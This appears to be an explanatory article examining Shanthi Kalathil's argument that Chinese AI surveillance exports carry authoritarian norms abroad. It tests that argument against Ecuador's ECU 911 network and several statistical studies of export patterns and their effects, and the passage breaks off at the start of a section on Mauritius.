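# Shanthi Kalathil on AI surveillance and the export of authoritarian technology

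## Who is Shanthi Kalathil, and how did she come to the subject?

Shanthi Kalathil is an American foreign policy analyst who has written about the internet and authoritarian rule since the early 2000s. She argues that surveillance technology built in authoritarian states, above all in China, spreads its makers' political norms, so a government that buys the cameras and software may also adopt assumptions about whom the state can watch and how much privacy people can expect. She makes this argument most fully in "The Cutting Edge of Sharp Power", a 2020 article written with two colleagues, but much of the reasoning comes from her earlier work on the internet, which barely covers artificial intelligence.

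Before she turned to research, Kalathil lived in Hong Kong and reported for the *Asian Wall Street Journal*. By January 2003 she was an associate at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington, which announced her book on the internet that month in the press release *Open Networks, Closed Regimes* (2003). She later worked as a senior democracy fellow at the US Agency for International Development (USAID), then the government's foreign aid agency, and as a consultant to the World Bank, which published her work on independent media as a check on governments. By 2017 she was running the International Forum for Democratic Studies (the Forum), the research arm of the National Endowment for Democracy (NED). Congress funds the NED to support democratic groups abroad, so the Forum openly takes the democratic side in the contest it studies.

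She then joined President Biden's National Security Council as coordinator for democracy and human rights. According to the McCain Institute's biographical page *Shanthi Kalathil*, she oversaw the organisation of the first Summit for Democracy, held in December 2021, and the drafting of the first US strategy on countering corruption, published the same month. She has since founded MDO Advisors, which helps organisations plan for geopolitical risk, and holds fellowships at the German Marshall Fund of the United States and the University of Southern California's Annenberg Center on Communication Leadership and Policy. She also sits on the boards of Radio Free Asia and the National Democratic Institute.

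Kalathil writes as an analyst of politics and information, not as an engineer. Her work on AI surveillance is part of a wider argument about who sets the rules for the systems people use to communicate.

### The internet under eight authoritarian governments

That argument began with *Open Networks, Closed Regimes* (Kalathil and Boas 2003), which Kalathil wrote with Taylor Boas, then a doctoral student in political science at Berkeley. The book disputed the belief, common in Washington at the time, that the internet would by itself undermine authoritarian rule. Ronald Reagan had predicted in 1989 that the microchip would bring down totalitarianism, and Bill Clinton and George W. Bush both spoke of the internet as a force for freedom. If they were right, democracies only had to encourage trade and help expand internet access, and political change would follow.

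Kalathil and Boas thought the belief was poorly reasoned. Its proponents treated the internet as a political force in itself, though its effects depend on how people use it. They seldom explained how internet access would bring down a government. They relied on striking stories of online protest and left out the uses that helped rulers. They also assumed that the internet would stay as hard to control as it had been in its early years, wherever it spread.

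To do better, the two compared eight countries: China, Cuba, Singapore, Vietnam, Burma, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Egypt. Most had unelected leaders and no legal opposition. Singapore and Egypt, which they classed as semi-authoritarian, held elections without real competition. For each country, they examined four areas of internet use (civil society, politics and the state, the economy, and activity from abroad) and asked whether use in each area challenged or strengthened the government. They studied China and Cuba most closely, conducting interviews inside both countries and reading laws, development plans and chat-room discussions. For the other six, they relied on published studies and online material.

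They found that governments were still in charge. In every case but Egypt, the state controlled much of the physical network, including the gateways to the outside world. Saudi Arabia kept the public offline for several years while it perfected a filtering system, then opened access in 1999. Cuba steered most of its citizens to a national network that carried only approved content. Elsewhere, a few well-publicised arrests led people to censor themselves, so the authorities didn't have to block everything. Some uses of the internet made rulers more popular. Singapore and Dubai, for example, improved government services by putting them online. Dissidents used the internet too, but they were few, and most people with a connection belonged to an elite that had something to lose.

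Kalathil still thought the technology could have political effects. In *Chinese Media and the Information Revolution* (Kalathil, 2002), she described how local officials in Guangxi province tried to hide the deaths of scores of miners in a flooded tin mine in July 2001. Local journalists, intimidated into not publishing the story, e-mailed what they knew to colleagues at regional papers. Web portals spread the resulting stories across the country until the central government sent investigators, and the police arrested the mine's owner. Kalathil took the case as proof that the state had lost its monopoly on information. She also suspected that the leadership was tolerating some online complaint as a safety valve, and she expected it to keep using the new media for its own purposes.

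Two findings in the 2003 book look more important now than they probably did then. First, authoritarian governments were learning from one another. China studied how Singapore combined a modern economy with political control, and Cuba took lessons and practical help from China. Second, foreign companies investing in China and Saudi Arabia provided software to filter websites and monitor traffic, whatever principles they upheld at home. Kalathil's later concern about technology exports was already present in the book, but there authoritarian governments were the customers, and the sellers were not yet based in their countries.

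For their eight cases, Kalathil and Boas chose governments that were still in power and deliberately left out episodes such as the fall of Suharto in Indonesia in 1998, in which students had used e-mail to coordinate protests. Their study can therefore show that a ruler may stay securely in power despite the internet, but not how often the internet helps to bring one down, and they confined their conclusions to the short and medium term. The internet was also still new when they wrote. In a survey of 20 Chinese cities that Kalathil cited in her 2002 article, only 12.3 per cent of residents used it. Their caution proved wise in the case of Egypt. They judged its government stable but allowed that the internet could help unrest to spread in a crisis, and in 2011 protesters who had organised partly on Facebook forced President Hosni Mubarak from office.

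In the book, Kalathil and Boas wrote, "The Internet itself has no inherent political value," and described it as only a tool. This is in tension with Kalathil's later views, because if it is true of the internet, it is not obvious why it should be false of a camera network. But the book also offers a way to reconcile the two. Following the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, Kalathil and Boas held that governments can regulate the internet through its underlying code as well as through law, and their own cases showed states building networks to suit themselves. On that view, politics enters when someone designs the system and writes its rules, so it matters who the designers are and whom they answer to.

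### From the Great Firewall to the global internet

By 2017 Kalathil believed that China was doing a growing share of that designing, for other countries as well as for itself. She made the case that March in *Beyond the Great Firewall* (Kalathil, 2017), a report for the Center for International Media Assistance (CIMA), which is part of the NED. The Great Firewall is the popular name for China's system of domestic internet censorship, and Kalathil argued that Beijing had managed the internet at home well enough to turn its attention abroad. On 4 May she took the argument to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Her written testimony, *Media and Beyond* (Kalathil, 2017), draws on the report and, like it, covers foreign news media, Hollywood, and the internet in turn.

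China was paying for broadcasters and training journalists in developing countries, and American studios were changing scripts to get their films into Chinese cinemas. Kalathil thought that in both cases Beijing had moved beyond censoring finished products and was influencing decisions about what got made. She saw the same ambition in how China dealt with the institutions, standards and companies behind the internet.

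The United States and its allies favour "multistakeholder" internet governance, in which engineers, companies, civil society groups and governments settle questions together. China prefers a "multilateral" process, in which states decide, ideally through UN bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). That preference reflects a doctrine of "internet sovereignty", under which each government controls the network inside its borders. Kalathil told the commission that a multilateral system would give authoritarian governments much more room to censor and conduct surveillance, and would let them present a crackdown on dissent as cybersecurity.

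China had some success with this. When the ITU's members rewrote a 1980s telecommunications treaty in 2012, 89 countries signed the new text and 55, including the United States, rejected it, according to the CIMA report. The count overstates support for China, though. Kalathil pointed out that many developing countries lean towards a state-led process because they lack the companies and civil society groups to have much influence in a process that includes such groups, and that Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance had deepened distrust of Washington. At a UN review in 2015, China got the word "multilateral" into the final document but failed to get "freedom of expression" and "democratic" removed.

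The report covers technical standards more briefly, but they are the topic closest to the later argument about surveillance. A standard is an agreed specification for how equipment works, and whatever it permits or prevents applies to every device that follows it. Before an ITU standards meeting in October 2016, China pressed for a scheme called Digital Object Architecture, which gives each object a lasting identifier that other systems can look up. China wanted the scheme to be compulsory for the "internet of things" (everyday objects that send and receive data) and overseen by the ITU. Kalathil warned that it could allow real-time surveillance of devices and individuals. The meeting did not adopt the scheme, so the episode is evidence of what China wanted but not of what the scheme would have done.

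Chinese companies offered a more practical route, since they could spread a way of working without a vote. Kalathil's main example was WeChat, the messaging service owned by China's Tencent, which by the report's count had 100 million users outside China. Messages passed through Tencent's servers, mostly in Shanghai, where Chinese surveillance and censorship law applied regardless of the sender's nationality. She also cited Ethiopia, where the equipment maker ZTE helped pay to expand WoredaNet, a network that links central officials with local districts but does little to help citizens find information for themselves.

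In her testimony, she made the same point about connected devices. China meant to become a leading producer of them and to help set the standards for the world market. She said any Chinese-led internet of things would reflect a government attitude to privacy "largely out of step with global democratic norms". As evidence, she cited the plan for a "social credit" system that would pool personal data on Chinese citizens. Her later claim about surveillance exports is nearly the same, but it concerns police cameras rather than household objects.

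It was also a forecast. The WeChat case shows that the Chinese state could read foreigners' messages, but Kalathil did not show that it was doing so widely, or that users abroad had come to expect less privacy as a result. She did not accuse the companies of malice towards their customers. She also thought that buyers used to stronger privacy protection might refuse the product, forcing China to choose between its firms' sales and its own control.

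### Sharp power, digital authoritarianism and the safe city

Kalathil did not mention artificial intelligence or urban camera systems to the commission. The terms she and others now use for them developed over the next few years.

"Soft power" is a country's ability to get what it wants through attraction and persuasion. Kalathil had already written in the CIMA report that the term did not fully describe what China was doing. At the end of 2017 two of her NED colleagues, Christopher Walker and Jessica Ludwig, proposed the term "sharp power" for authoritarian states' use of censorship, manipulation and pressure on institutions to gain influence abroad. An example from her report shows the difference. In 2013 a Sony executive in China advised colleagues to drop a scene in the film *Pixels* in which aliens blow a hole in the Great Wall, out of concern for the film's release in China rather than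 attraction to the country.

"Digital authoritarianism" is a government's use of digital technology to watch, censor and control people. The Great Firewall is an example, and so would be a face-recognition system that police use to track a minority or an opposition party. The tools can be home-made, Chinese or American. Digital authoritarianism is something a government does to people, usually its own, while sharp power is something one country does to another. A Chinese camera network in a foreign capital might involve both or neither.

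A "safe city" is a package that technology companies sell to cities for policing and emergencies. It includes cameras on streets, junctions and public buildings, and usually other sensors such as number-plate readers. Cables or mobile networks carry the pictures to storage servers and to a command centre, where police and dispatchers watch them, take emergency calls and send out patrols. "Smart city" is the wider term for data-driven city management, which can cover traffic lights, parking and water meters without any policing.

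Most of this works without AI. A plain camera network is limited by its staff, because an operator can follow only a few screens at once and the police mostly consult the recordings after a crime. AI is used in the software that interprets the pictures. A face-recognition program turns each face into a string of numbers and compares it with the faces on a watch list. Other programs read number plates, search a week of video for a man in a red jacket, or alert the operator when a crowd gathers. The most powerful systems combine these sightings with other records, such as police files or phone data, so that an officer can trace one person's movements across a city and over months.

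The hardware does not determine several of the most important choices, including who may add a name to the watch list, how long the recordings stay on file, and whether an officer needs a judge's permission to search them. In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) takes much the same view of AI in general that Kalathil and Boas took of the internet, arguing that its political effects depend on a country's institutions, the strength of its civil society and how it adopts the technology. For her later argument, Kalathil has to show that the seller makes a difference too.

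## How does she think surveillance technology carries authoritarian practice abroad?

Kalathil gave her fullest answer in January 2020 in *The Cutting Edge of Sharp Power*, written with the two colleagues who had proposed the term "sharp power" (Walker, Kalathil and Ludwig 2020). Most of its fourteen pages cover online propaganda, censorship and pressure on institutions such as universities and sports leagues. The argument about surveillance takes up a few pages, scattered among other topics. All three signed the whole text, so its claims are joint.

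### From everyday data to political norms

The argument starts with machine learning, in which software learns to find patterns in large amounts of data and draw conclusions from them. Face recognition depends on it, as do some predictive tools used in criminal justice. Walker and colleagues think it has also given governments more sources of information for surveillance. Cameras and spyware still matter, but people now produce usable records whenever they shop online, update a social media account or join a rewards programme. Household devices also collect data. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner maps the floor plan, and a heart monitor registers physical and emotional changes. Each record reveals little by itself, but whoever combines them can reconstruct a person's habits, personality and even medical conditions, and the person may have agreed to this in the terms of service.

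All of that could happen in any country with modern software, but the three see something more specific in China, where the ruling party has been combining convenience, surveillance and censorship in the same products. Their example is WeChat, which had grown from a messaging service into an app for payments and much else. It restricts political content and has required some users to supply a "faceprint", a facial scan that identifies them. Someone who relies on the app every day can't easily refuse the surveillance and censorship. They add that China increasingly packages this model for foreigners as part of the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of lending and construction abroad. They don't name a country that has bought all three elements together.

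Foreign governments have their own reasons to buy. Developing countries in particular want to get more people online and speed up growth, and when China offers the equipment and software, some overlook the political risks of a closer relationship.

The supplier may also keep a connection to the system after the sale. If a company with ties to the Chinese state provides face recognition or translation software, the party-state may gain access to the data that foreign users put through it. Developers in China can then use the data to improve tools that monitor public opinion or write automated comments. In 2021 the Forum published *Double-Edged Sword*, a report by Samantha Hoffman, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. Kalathil commented on the report, which describes a 2018 agreement between Zimbabwe and the Chinese company CloudWalk to build a national face-recognition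 system. As an open part of the deal, Zimbabwe agreed to send its citizens' biometric data to China, where CloudWalk could use it to get better at recognising faces from different ethnic groups.

Kalathil returned to the question of data under her own name in *The Evolution of Authoritarian Digital Influence* (Kalathil, 2020), published in October 2020 in *PRISM*, a journal of the US National Defense University. The paper is mainly about influence operations, such as fake social media accounts, and expressly leaves out repression inside authoritarian countries. In a short passage on surveillance, she sees early signs that the public's greater acceptance of health surveillance during COVID-19 might let the Chinese party-state extend its own surveillance at home and abroad, because new partnerships in various places could help it collect and process data. Her source for those partnerships is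 a March 2020 news story about AI surveillance in Marseille. She gives no instance of health data reaching Beijing.

Finally, Walker and colleagues write that when platforms from authoritarian countries spread to democracies, "authoritarian political norms may come along for the ride". Where civil society and government oversight are weak, the technology may help a government restrict political activity, and people may come to see this as normal. They also apply this argument to Russia, whose companies sell systems modelled on SORM, which gives the Russian authorities copies of all internet traffic, to clients in Latin America, the Middle East and the former communist countries of Eurasia.

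The three qualify these claims by saying that autocracies can't simply recreate their surveillance states overseas, because a technology's effects depend on who uses it, on each society's legal safeguards and on how well democracies defend their values in international institutions. Some buyers are in democracies. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, had sold safe-city projects to municipalities in Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain. The three also deny that technology made in democracies is inherently friendly to free expression, and acknowledge that Western researchers and companies supplied know-how and capital for China's surveillance of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Their remaining claim is about risk, which they think is greatest where nobody is checking what the government does.

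### Ecuador's ECU 911

Ecuador's emergency and camera network, ECU 911, is the only foreign surveillance system whose history the 2020 article covers, even briefly. Walker and colleagues mention it mainly to show how local civil society groups can help expose what an imported system does. But enough is known about ECU 911 to test the rest of the argument against it.

Ecuador sought out the system. In *La cooperación entre Ecuador y China en tecnologías de seguridad*, Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane (2023) trace the search to 2008, when President Rafael Correa's government set up a commission to study smart-city projects in six countries, including Britain, Brazil and the United States. Officials who visited Beijing during that year's Olympics liked what they saw. China offered to finance a similar system on condition that CEIEC, a Chinese state-owned company, built it. Correa wanted to depend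 less on Washington and was already seeking Chinese money, and his government accepted.

The China Development Bank lent Ecuador about $240 million to set up the ECU 911 security service. AidData, a research group that tracks Chinese lending, thinks the money came from a larger 2011 credit and infers the loan's terms from that. On that basis, *CDB provides $240 million loan to set up security service ECU 911* lists an interest rate of 7.159 per cent over eight years. As security, Ecuador's state oil company had to sell PetroChina at least 72,000 barrels a day. CEIEC put the system together, and many of the cameras came from Huawei.

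Ecuador had several emergency numbers that worked badly, and the new system put the police, fire brigades, ambulances and disaster agencies on a single number. The stated purpose of the cameras was to reduce street violence and help with emergencies. The first centre opened near Guayaquil in February 2012, and 15 more followed. By 2016 the network had taken about 62 million calls, some 10 million of them for real emergencies, and ran about 4,600 cameras.

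In April 2019, *The New York Times* reported that Ecuador's intelligence agency also had access to the footage. Correa had left office two years earlier and fallen out with his successor, Lenín Moreno. According to Flores, a journalist at Global Voices, Moreno said such practices were no longer part of his government. An intelligence official later confirmed to Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane that the agency had access, but said it seldom used the footage because it yielded no strategic information. The two researchers consider the newspaper's report one-sided because the reporters consulted nobody linked to Correa's government. Their own evidence has a similar weakness, since all five people they quote are current or former officials, and the claim that the footage was seldom used comes from the agency under suspicion. The agency's access is therefore well established, but it is unclear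 how often agents used it against Correa's critics.

The intelligence agency's access is the best evidence from Ecuador for the argument. An emergency service was also used for political purposes, in a country that had no data protection law at the time. The managers had rules on who could handle recordings, but these did not stop the agency from getting access.

The case also shows that a buyer can become dependent on its supplier. CEIEC wrote the software that connects the parts of the network and handed over the source code, but Ecuador's technicians never changed it themselves and asked CEIEC to do it. When CEIEC raised the price of technical support, Ecuador let the contract lapse from January 2019. Officials then found that updating the system without the company would mean replacing all the equipment. Autonomía Digital's *The Impact of China's Digital Security Model in Ecuador* (2026),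 a more critical account, argues that the loan tied the country to its Chinese suppliers and left little room for independent audits.

This dependence is commercial, though, and does not show that Beijing saw any data. Even *The Weight of China in Ecuador*, a hostile article in the US military magazine *Diálogo Américas*, presents Chinese access only as a possibility that experts warn about.

There is less evidence for the machine-learning part. According to Biometric Update's *Ecuador tackles crime with Chinese facial recognition technology*, China's state news agency credited face recognition and other Chinese monitoring technology with a 24 per cent fall in crime. AidData, citing Ecuador's statistics institute, puts the fall at 11.8 per cent. Neither figure separates the effect of the cameras from other changes in those years. Anaís Córdova, who studied the system with the digital rights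 group Access Now, told Flores (2022), in *‘We are living under constant video surveillance in Ecuador’*, that security does not depend on the number of cameras. China also paid for a $10 million laboratory at the network's headquarters, which President Xi Jinping opened in November 2016, according to AidData's *Chinese Government provides $10 million grant for ECU 911 Project*. Staff there experimented with turning footage into data. None of this amounts to profiles of individual citizens. The intelligence agency used Watson, an AI system made by the American company IBM, for its daily analysis.

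Other parts of her account fit Ecuador only loosely. China offered finance, construction and equipment in one package, but the first centre opened six years before Ecuador joined the Belt and Road Initiative in 2018. Ecuador wanted safer streets and a working emergency number, not internet access, and censorship played no part.

The claim about norms is the hardest to reconcile with the evidence from Ecuador. Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane found that officials copied British practice for the cameras and American practice for emergency calls. Britain's College of Policing sent specialists to train the camera operators, who were always Ecuadorian. The researchers conclude that nothing justifies calling the network an imported model of authoritarian surveillance. Walker and colleagues had also denied that autocrats hand over a blueprint, so this conclusion does not refute them. But if the operators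 learned partly from British police, it is hard to say which of their habits came from China.

### The network since its builders left

By the end of 2020, Correa had left office, the government had dissolved the intelligence agency, and the United States had sanctioned CEIEC over its work for Venezuela's government. But no later president shut down ECU 911, and the network now reaches much further than it did when CEIEC built it.

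ECU 911 still has more than 6,000 cameras of its own, about as many as several years ago. Its network has grown through connections to other systems. *Alrededor de 21 mil cámaras de municipios están interconectadas al ECU 911* (Merizalde, 2026) reported in August that 50 local governments had linked about 21,000 cameras to it. ECU 911's director told legislators that staff look at those cameras only on demand, according to *Cámaras de Segura EP* (Romero Páez, 2026). *Más de 6 000 cámaras del ECU 911 vigilan la jornada electoral* (Clavijo, 2026) reported that ECU 911 assigned 1,285 of its own cameras solely to the areas around polling places during the vote on 29 November.

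Ecuadorians are still arguing about who may conduct surveillance. In August 2026 the national government took control of video surveillance in Quito, and the mayor denied that the city had misused its cameras, according to Teleamazonas' *Pabel Muñoz* (2026). A year earlier, the dispute was about a new intelligence law. Fundación Karisma (2025), a Colombian digital rights group, argued in a court brief that the law let officials collect any kind of information without a judge's order or independent supervision. Ecuador's Constitutional Court had already provisionally suspended the articles in question on 4 August 2025.

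A separate bill would regulate video surveillance. In June 2026, while legislators were working on it, the director of ECU 911 asked for access to public and private cameras in specific cases, according to Asamblea Nacional del Ecuador's *ECU 911 plantea integrar cámaras públicas y privadas para fortalecer la seguridad*. In October, more than fourteen years after the first ECU 911 centre opened, the committee was still hearing experts, according to Asamblea Nacional del Ecuador's *Expertos presentan aportes a proyectos de ley sobre telecomunicaciones*.

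Cameras became a normal part of government in Ecuador before the law adequately covered them, much as Walker and colleagues would expect. But Ecuador's own authorities have run the network without the Chinese builder's support since 2019, and local governments have extended it by linking their cameras. The original supplier's norms seem to add little to an explanation based on these domestic decisions.

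### Does it matter where a technology was designed?

Walker and colleagues argue that it matters where surveillance technology is designed, even though a government that nobody checks can misuse any company's cameras. In an authoritarian state, they say, little that affects the government's strategic interests happens without official guidance, and no independent groups press developers to protect vulnerable people. Open societies have such groups, and the public debate they start can influence what companies build. Kalathil held a similar view in 2003, that politics enters a network through the people who write its rules.

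They give two examples of such debate. In one, a whistleblower revealed that Google was working on a censored search engine for China, and there was an outcry. In the other, San Francisco banned its own agencies from using face recognition that had not gone through formal review, approval and public disclosure. The Google case fits the premise, since the protest began where the engineers worked, but the San Francisco case doesn't, because the city was regulating its own use of a technology, wherever it came from. That is evidence that the buyer's institutions matter. Public debate in the West also did not prevent Western companies from contributing to surveillance in Xinjiang.

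Their example of a norm that did spread abroad comes from TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Leaked documents showed in 2019 that the company had told moderators to censor videos mentioning Tiananmen Square or Tibetan independence. TikTok said it had since replaced the instructions. But TikTok ran the service itself and could decide what foreigners saw. The buyer of a camera network usually runs it with its own staff, as Ecuador did, so the seller has less say. Hoffman cites an intermediate case in Uganda, where Huawei helped to build 11 monitoring centres. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, Huawei technicians assisted intelligence agents who wanted to spy on opposition politicians. The supplier's staff contributed directly to the abuse, but at the request of Ugandan officials, and the design of the equipment may have had little to do with it.

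Hoffman makes a better case for the role of design. She points out that buyers can't remove the features built into a system, and she traces some of those features to Chinese standards. In 2015 a group that included Chinese police departments, research institutes and the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua drafted a national standard for face recognition in security systems. She writes that such standards include fields for a person's nationality and ethnic identity. Chinese procurement contracts draw on these standards, so companies have a reason to build the fields in. A foreign police force might then receive a tool for sorting people by ethnicity without having asked for it.

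She also explains why buyers may not notice. Smart-city systems combine public services with political control, as the Chinese party does in its idea of "social management". A smart electricity meter gives the customer an accurate bill, but the same readings can alert the police to an unusual number of people in a flat. Residents see the benefit at once but don't notice the drawback until much later, if ever. Hoffman still thinks the risk depends on the buyer. She thinks any of these technologies could serve coercion "if left without effective democratic oversight", and she considers deliberate misuse less likely in the French and German cities that have bought them.

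The two halves of the argument are therefore partly compatible. Design determines what a system can do easily and what it records by default, while local law and politics determine what officials can get away with. An ethnicity field does no harm if the police leave it empty, but once it exists, a later government can simply order them to fill it in. Strict rules would contain most systems, whoever made them, and a ruler under no restraint could abuse American and Chinese systems alike, so the country of design probably matters most to buyers that have some oversight but lack the expertise to inspect what they have bought.

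Walker and colleagues don't go that far, and nothing in their article measures how much design adds. Measuring it would require comparing governments that had similar safeguards but bought from different countries, to see whether the customers of Chinese companies went on to watch their citizens more closely. Ecuador can't be used for this comparison because its intelligence agency had Chinese-built cameras and American analytical software at the same time. The official who described both thought the American product was more useful.

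## Does the evidence on exports bear her out?

Warnings about Chinese surveillance exports often combine three separate claims: that China leads the world in selling these systems, that authoritarian governments are the keenest buyers, and that buying them makes a country less free. Kalathil's argument about political norms depends mostly on the third. China could dominate the market without changing any customer's politics, and repressive governments could buy most of the cameras because they were already conducting surveillance. Researchers have good evidence of China's lead, but they disagree about who buys the systems and have only recently begun to measure the effects.

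### How much of the market does China have?

Steven Feldstein published one of the first worldwide counts of AI surveillance in *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), written for the Carnegie Endowment. He had one full-time researcher and some volunteers search public material on 176 countries, such as newspapers, company websites and academic articles. They relied most on major newspapers and accepted blogs and similar sources only when several agreed. They included a country in the index if they found at least one of three kinds of system: a smart-city or safe-city platform, face recognition, or "smart policing" software, which analyses data to direct police work or predict crime.

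Seventy-five countries qualified. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries, with Huawei alone supplying at least 50, and American companies supplied 32. A 2022 update raised the total to 97. Feldstein reported it in *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance*, which he wrote for the Forum, Kalathil's former employer. The update also covered social media monitoring software, which was not one of the 2019 paper's three categories, so some of the increase may come from a wider definition.

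The index records only whether a country has such a system, so it treats a small trial the same as a nationwide network, and lawful police work the same as spying on the opposition. Governments hide what their systems can do and some companies exaggerate it, so Feldstein could not always tell how much a system really used AI.

In *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (2020), the political scientist Sheena Greitens used a stricter definition. She counted only platforms that combine data from several sources and support a command centre, so a city that had just bought Chinese cameras did not qualify. Her team searched company, government and media reports in four languages and found Chinese platforms in at least 80 countries between 2008 and 2019.

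The suppliers' own figures are higher and harder to check. Huawei's 2018 annual report put its "safe city solutions" in over 700 cities and more than 100 countries and regions, triple the number in its 2015 report. Research groups writing in 2018 and 2019 had covered between 18 and 52 countries. Greitens thought the true figure probably lay in between, because Huawei had a commercial reason to exaggerate. The phrase "safe city solutions" also doesn't specify how much Huawei supplied in each place, and several firms often contribute to one project. *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, Carter and Carter's 2025 study of Huawei's effect on its customers, nevertheless repeats the figure of 700 cities as fact.

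Beraja, Kao and colleagues counted sales instead of countries in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*. For the 2025 version, the four economists started from Feldstein's sources and searched the websites and press coverage of the companies named there. They then did the same for companies on a list of nearly 2,900 from a financial database. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter, but its 250 deals were only about 15 per cent of the total. The United States made 215. For smart-city systems alone, China had 158 deals and Germany 124.

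China is a large exporter in general, so the economists also compared surveillance AI with 16 categories of other advanced goods, including robotics and drones. For each pair of countries, they checked whether one had sold the other anything in the category. Most exporters sold surveillance AI to far fewer countries than they sold other advanced goods. China was an exception, with an advantage of 47 percentage points over the usual pattern. The United States had the second-largest advantage, which was more than ten points smaller.

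This comparison has a weakness: the economists took the AI deals mostly from company announcements and news reports, but the other trade from UN statistics. Research assistants confirmed that each source described a real deal, but companies don't always build what they announce. American firms might also avoid publicizing sales to dictators, though the results changed little when the economists left out the United States.

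They trace part of China's lead to its police. In earlier work, they found that Chinese companies with police contracts gained access to government data, such as video from street cameras, which they could use to train their software. Those companies then became more likely to export. This supports Kalathil's view that surveillance at home shapes what China sells abroad, though it shows only that the software improved, not that foreign buyers received any political assumptions with it.

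### Are authoritarian governments the keenest buyers?

Feldstein's index suggests that autocracies are not the main users of AI surveillance. In 2019, 51 per cent of advanced democracies had it, compared with 37 per cent of closed autocracies and 41 per cent of the countries in between. In the 2022 update, 52 of the 97 countries with AI surveillance were democracies. Greitens likewise found little correlation between a country's level of democracy and its adoption of a Chinese platform.

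But democracies tend to be richer and buy more technology of most kinds. The deals that Beraja and colleagues collected show a difference when Chinese sales are counted separately. The researchers divided the 100 largest economies into mature democracies and all others, using a standard score of how democratic each country is.

| Average number of deals per importing country, 2008–2021 | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
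|---|---|---|
| From all exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies bought more than twice as many systems overall but slightly fewer from China. Relative to its sales of other advanced goods, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to a weak democracy or an autocracy than to a mature democracy, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 42 points. American exports did not show this pattern. IBM, Microsoft and Google have restricted their own sales, but the Chinese pattern was already present, though weaker, before the first restriction in 2018.

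The economists then compared the timing of purchases with unrest, which they measured using a database of news events. The database covers protests and violence as well as milder events such as investigations and expressions of disapproval. In weak democracies and autocracies, a large rise in unrest (one standard deviation) raised the chance of a Chinese surveillance deal in the same year by 7 to 10 percentage points, depending on what else they took into account. Purchases did not rise in the two years before or after unrest.

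Imports of Chinese weapons also followed this pattern, but imports of American surveillance AI, imports of other advanced Chinese goods and purchases by mature democracies did not. The economists conclude that some governments buy Chinese surveillance AI to suppress dissent. The timing is a little surprising, though, because a government could hardly plan, finance and sign for a whole network within months of a protest. Ecuador took about four years to get from its first study of such systems to its first ECU 911 centre. Unrest may mostly speed up deals that officials were already discussing.

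The political scientists Carter and Carter reached a different result for Huawei. They used AidData's record of 153 Huawei projects, worth about $1.6 billion, in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. Projects were more likely to go to countries that were populous, poor or already receiving Chinese aid. Once they allowed for such factors, whether the recipient was a democracy made no difference.

The raw figures depend heavily on Indonesia, the largest customer. Democracies received about 55 per cent of the money if Indonesia is included, but autocracies received nearly 70 per cent if it is left out. The figures also depend on the definition of democracy. The study counts Indonesia as a democracy, but Stanford CDDRL's *Huawei and Global Authoritarianism*, a summary of the research, points out that Freedom House rates only one of the top 20 recipients, Costa Rica, as "Free".

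The two studies conflict less than they first appear to, because they cover different products. About 90 per cent of Huawei's money went to communications projects, and almost every government wants a cheap telephone network. Beraja and colleagues studied a narrower group of products, centred on face recognition, and found that less democratic governments preferred Chinese suppliers for them.

### Does buying the systems make a country less free?

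In 2020, Greitens called rigorous evidence on the effects of Chinese surveillance platforms abroad "thin to nonexistent". The two newer statistical studies are attempts to provide some.

Beraja and colleagues tracked the quality of elections in 46 weak democracies and autocracies from the mid-2000s to about 2020, using an index that includes harassment of the opposition and media bias. Quality fell further in countries that had imported more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest. Mature democracies that did the same showed no consistent decline. The economists don't claim the imports caused the decline. They think it more likely that rulers who wanted greater control bought surveillance technology and weakened elections at the same time.

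They also ran the test on American exports, and the result is a problem for Kalathil's argument. When weak democracies and autocracies imported American surveillance AI during unrest, election quality fell by about 0.67 points on the index, compared with 0.56 for Chinese imports. The American figure is less certain. But if Chinese systems carried authoritarian norms and American systems did not, the decline should have been clearly steeper among China's customers.

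The economists also report, cautiously, that one of the 21 countries that imported the most Chinese AI during unrest later became a full democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported less. With only six such changes in all, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Carter and Carter come closer to showing cause and effect. They used countries without Huawei projects to predict how much digital repression each recipient would have had without one. Before the projects began, the predictions closely matched the recipients' records, so the researchers attribute the gap that opened afterwards to Huawei. Their measures cover internet filtering, internet shutdowns, social media monitoring, and arrests for online posts. The data come from V-Dem, a research project that asks country experts to rate political conditions.

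All four rose in autocracies after a Huawei project. The increases were 10 to 25 per cent of the average difference between autocracies and democracies, and most grew over the following decade. The researchers found no clear effect in democracies, which they credit to courts, independent media and active civil society groups. Their example is Costa Rica, where prosecutors raided the president's offices in 2020 after he had set up a unit to compile confidential personal data. However, their account does not connect that unit to Huawei's equipment.

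The finding for democracies is also less reassuring than the summary suggests. For social media monitoring, the estimated effect in democracies is between half and three-quarters of the effect in autocracies. That estimate is too uncertain to establish an increase or to show that the technology is safe in democracies. In Zambia, Huawei engineers helped an elected government's security forces intercept journalists' encrypted messages and track the journalists down.

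This is the strongest evidence for the 2020 article's claim that the technology is most dangerous where nobody checks the government. It is weaker evidence about AI, because most of the projects supplied ordinary telecoms equipment and the data end in 2017. Carter and Carter found that general growth in internet, broadband and telephone use did not increase repression, and neither did Chinese aid or weapons. But they did not compare Huawei's customers with governments that had bought similar equipment from a Western company, so their results don't isolate the influence of a Chinese supplier.

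#### The Mauritius Safe City project

Statistics of this kind can't show how a surveillance system affects a democracy that is already in trouble. *Smart Cities and Democratic Vulnerabilities* (Kerley, Kasenally and colleagues, 2022), written for the Forum, examines Mauritius and Brazil. Roukaya Kasenally of the University of Mauritius wrote the essay on her country, long one of Africa's leading democracies.

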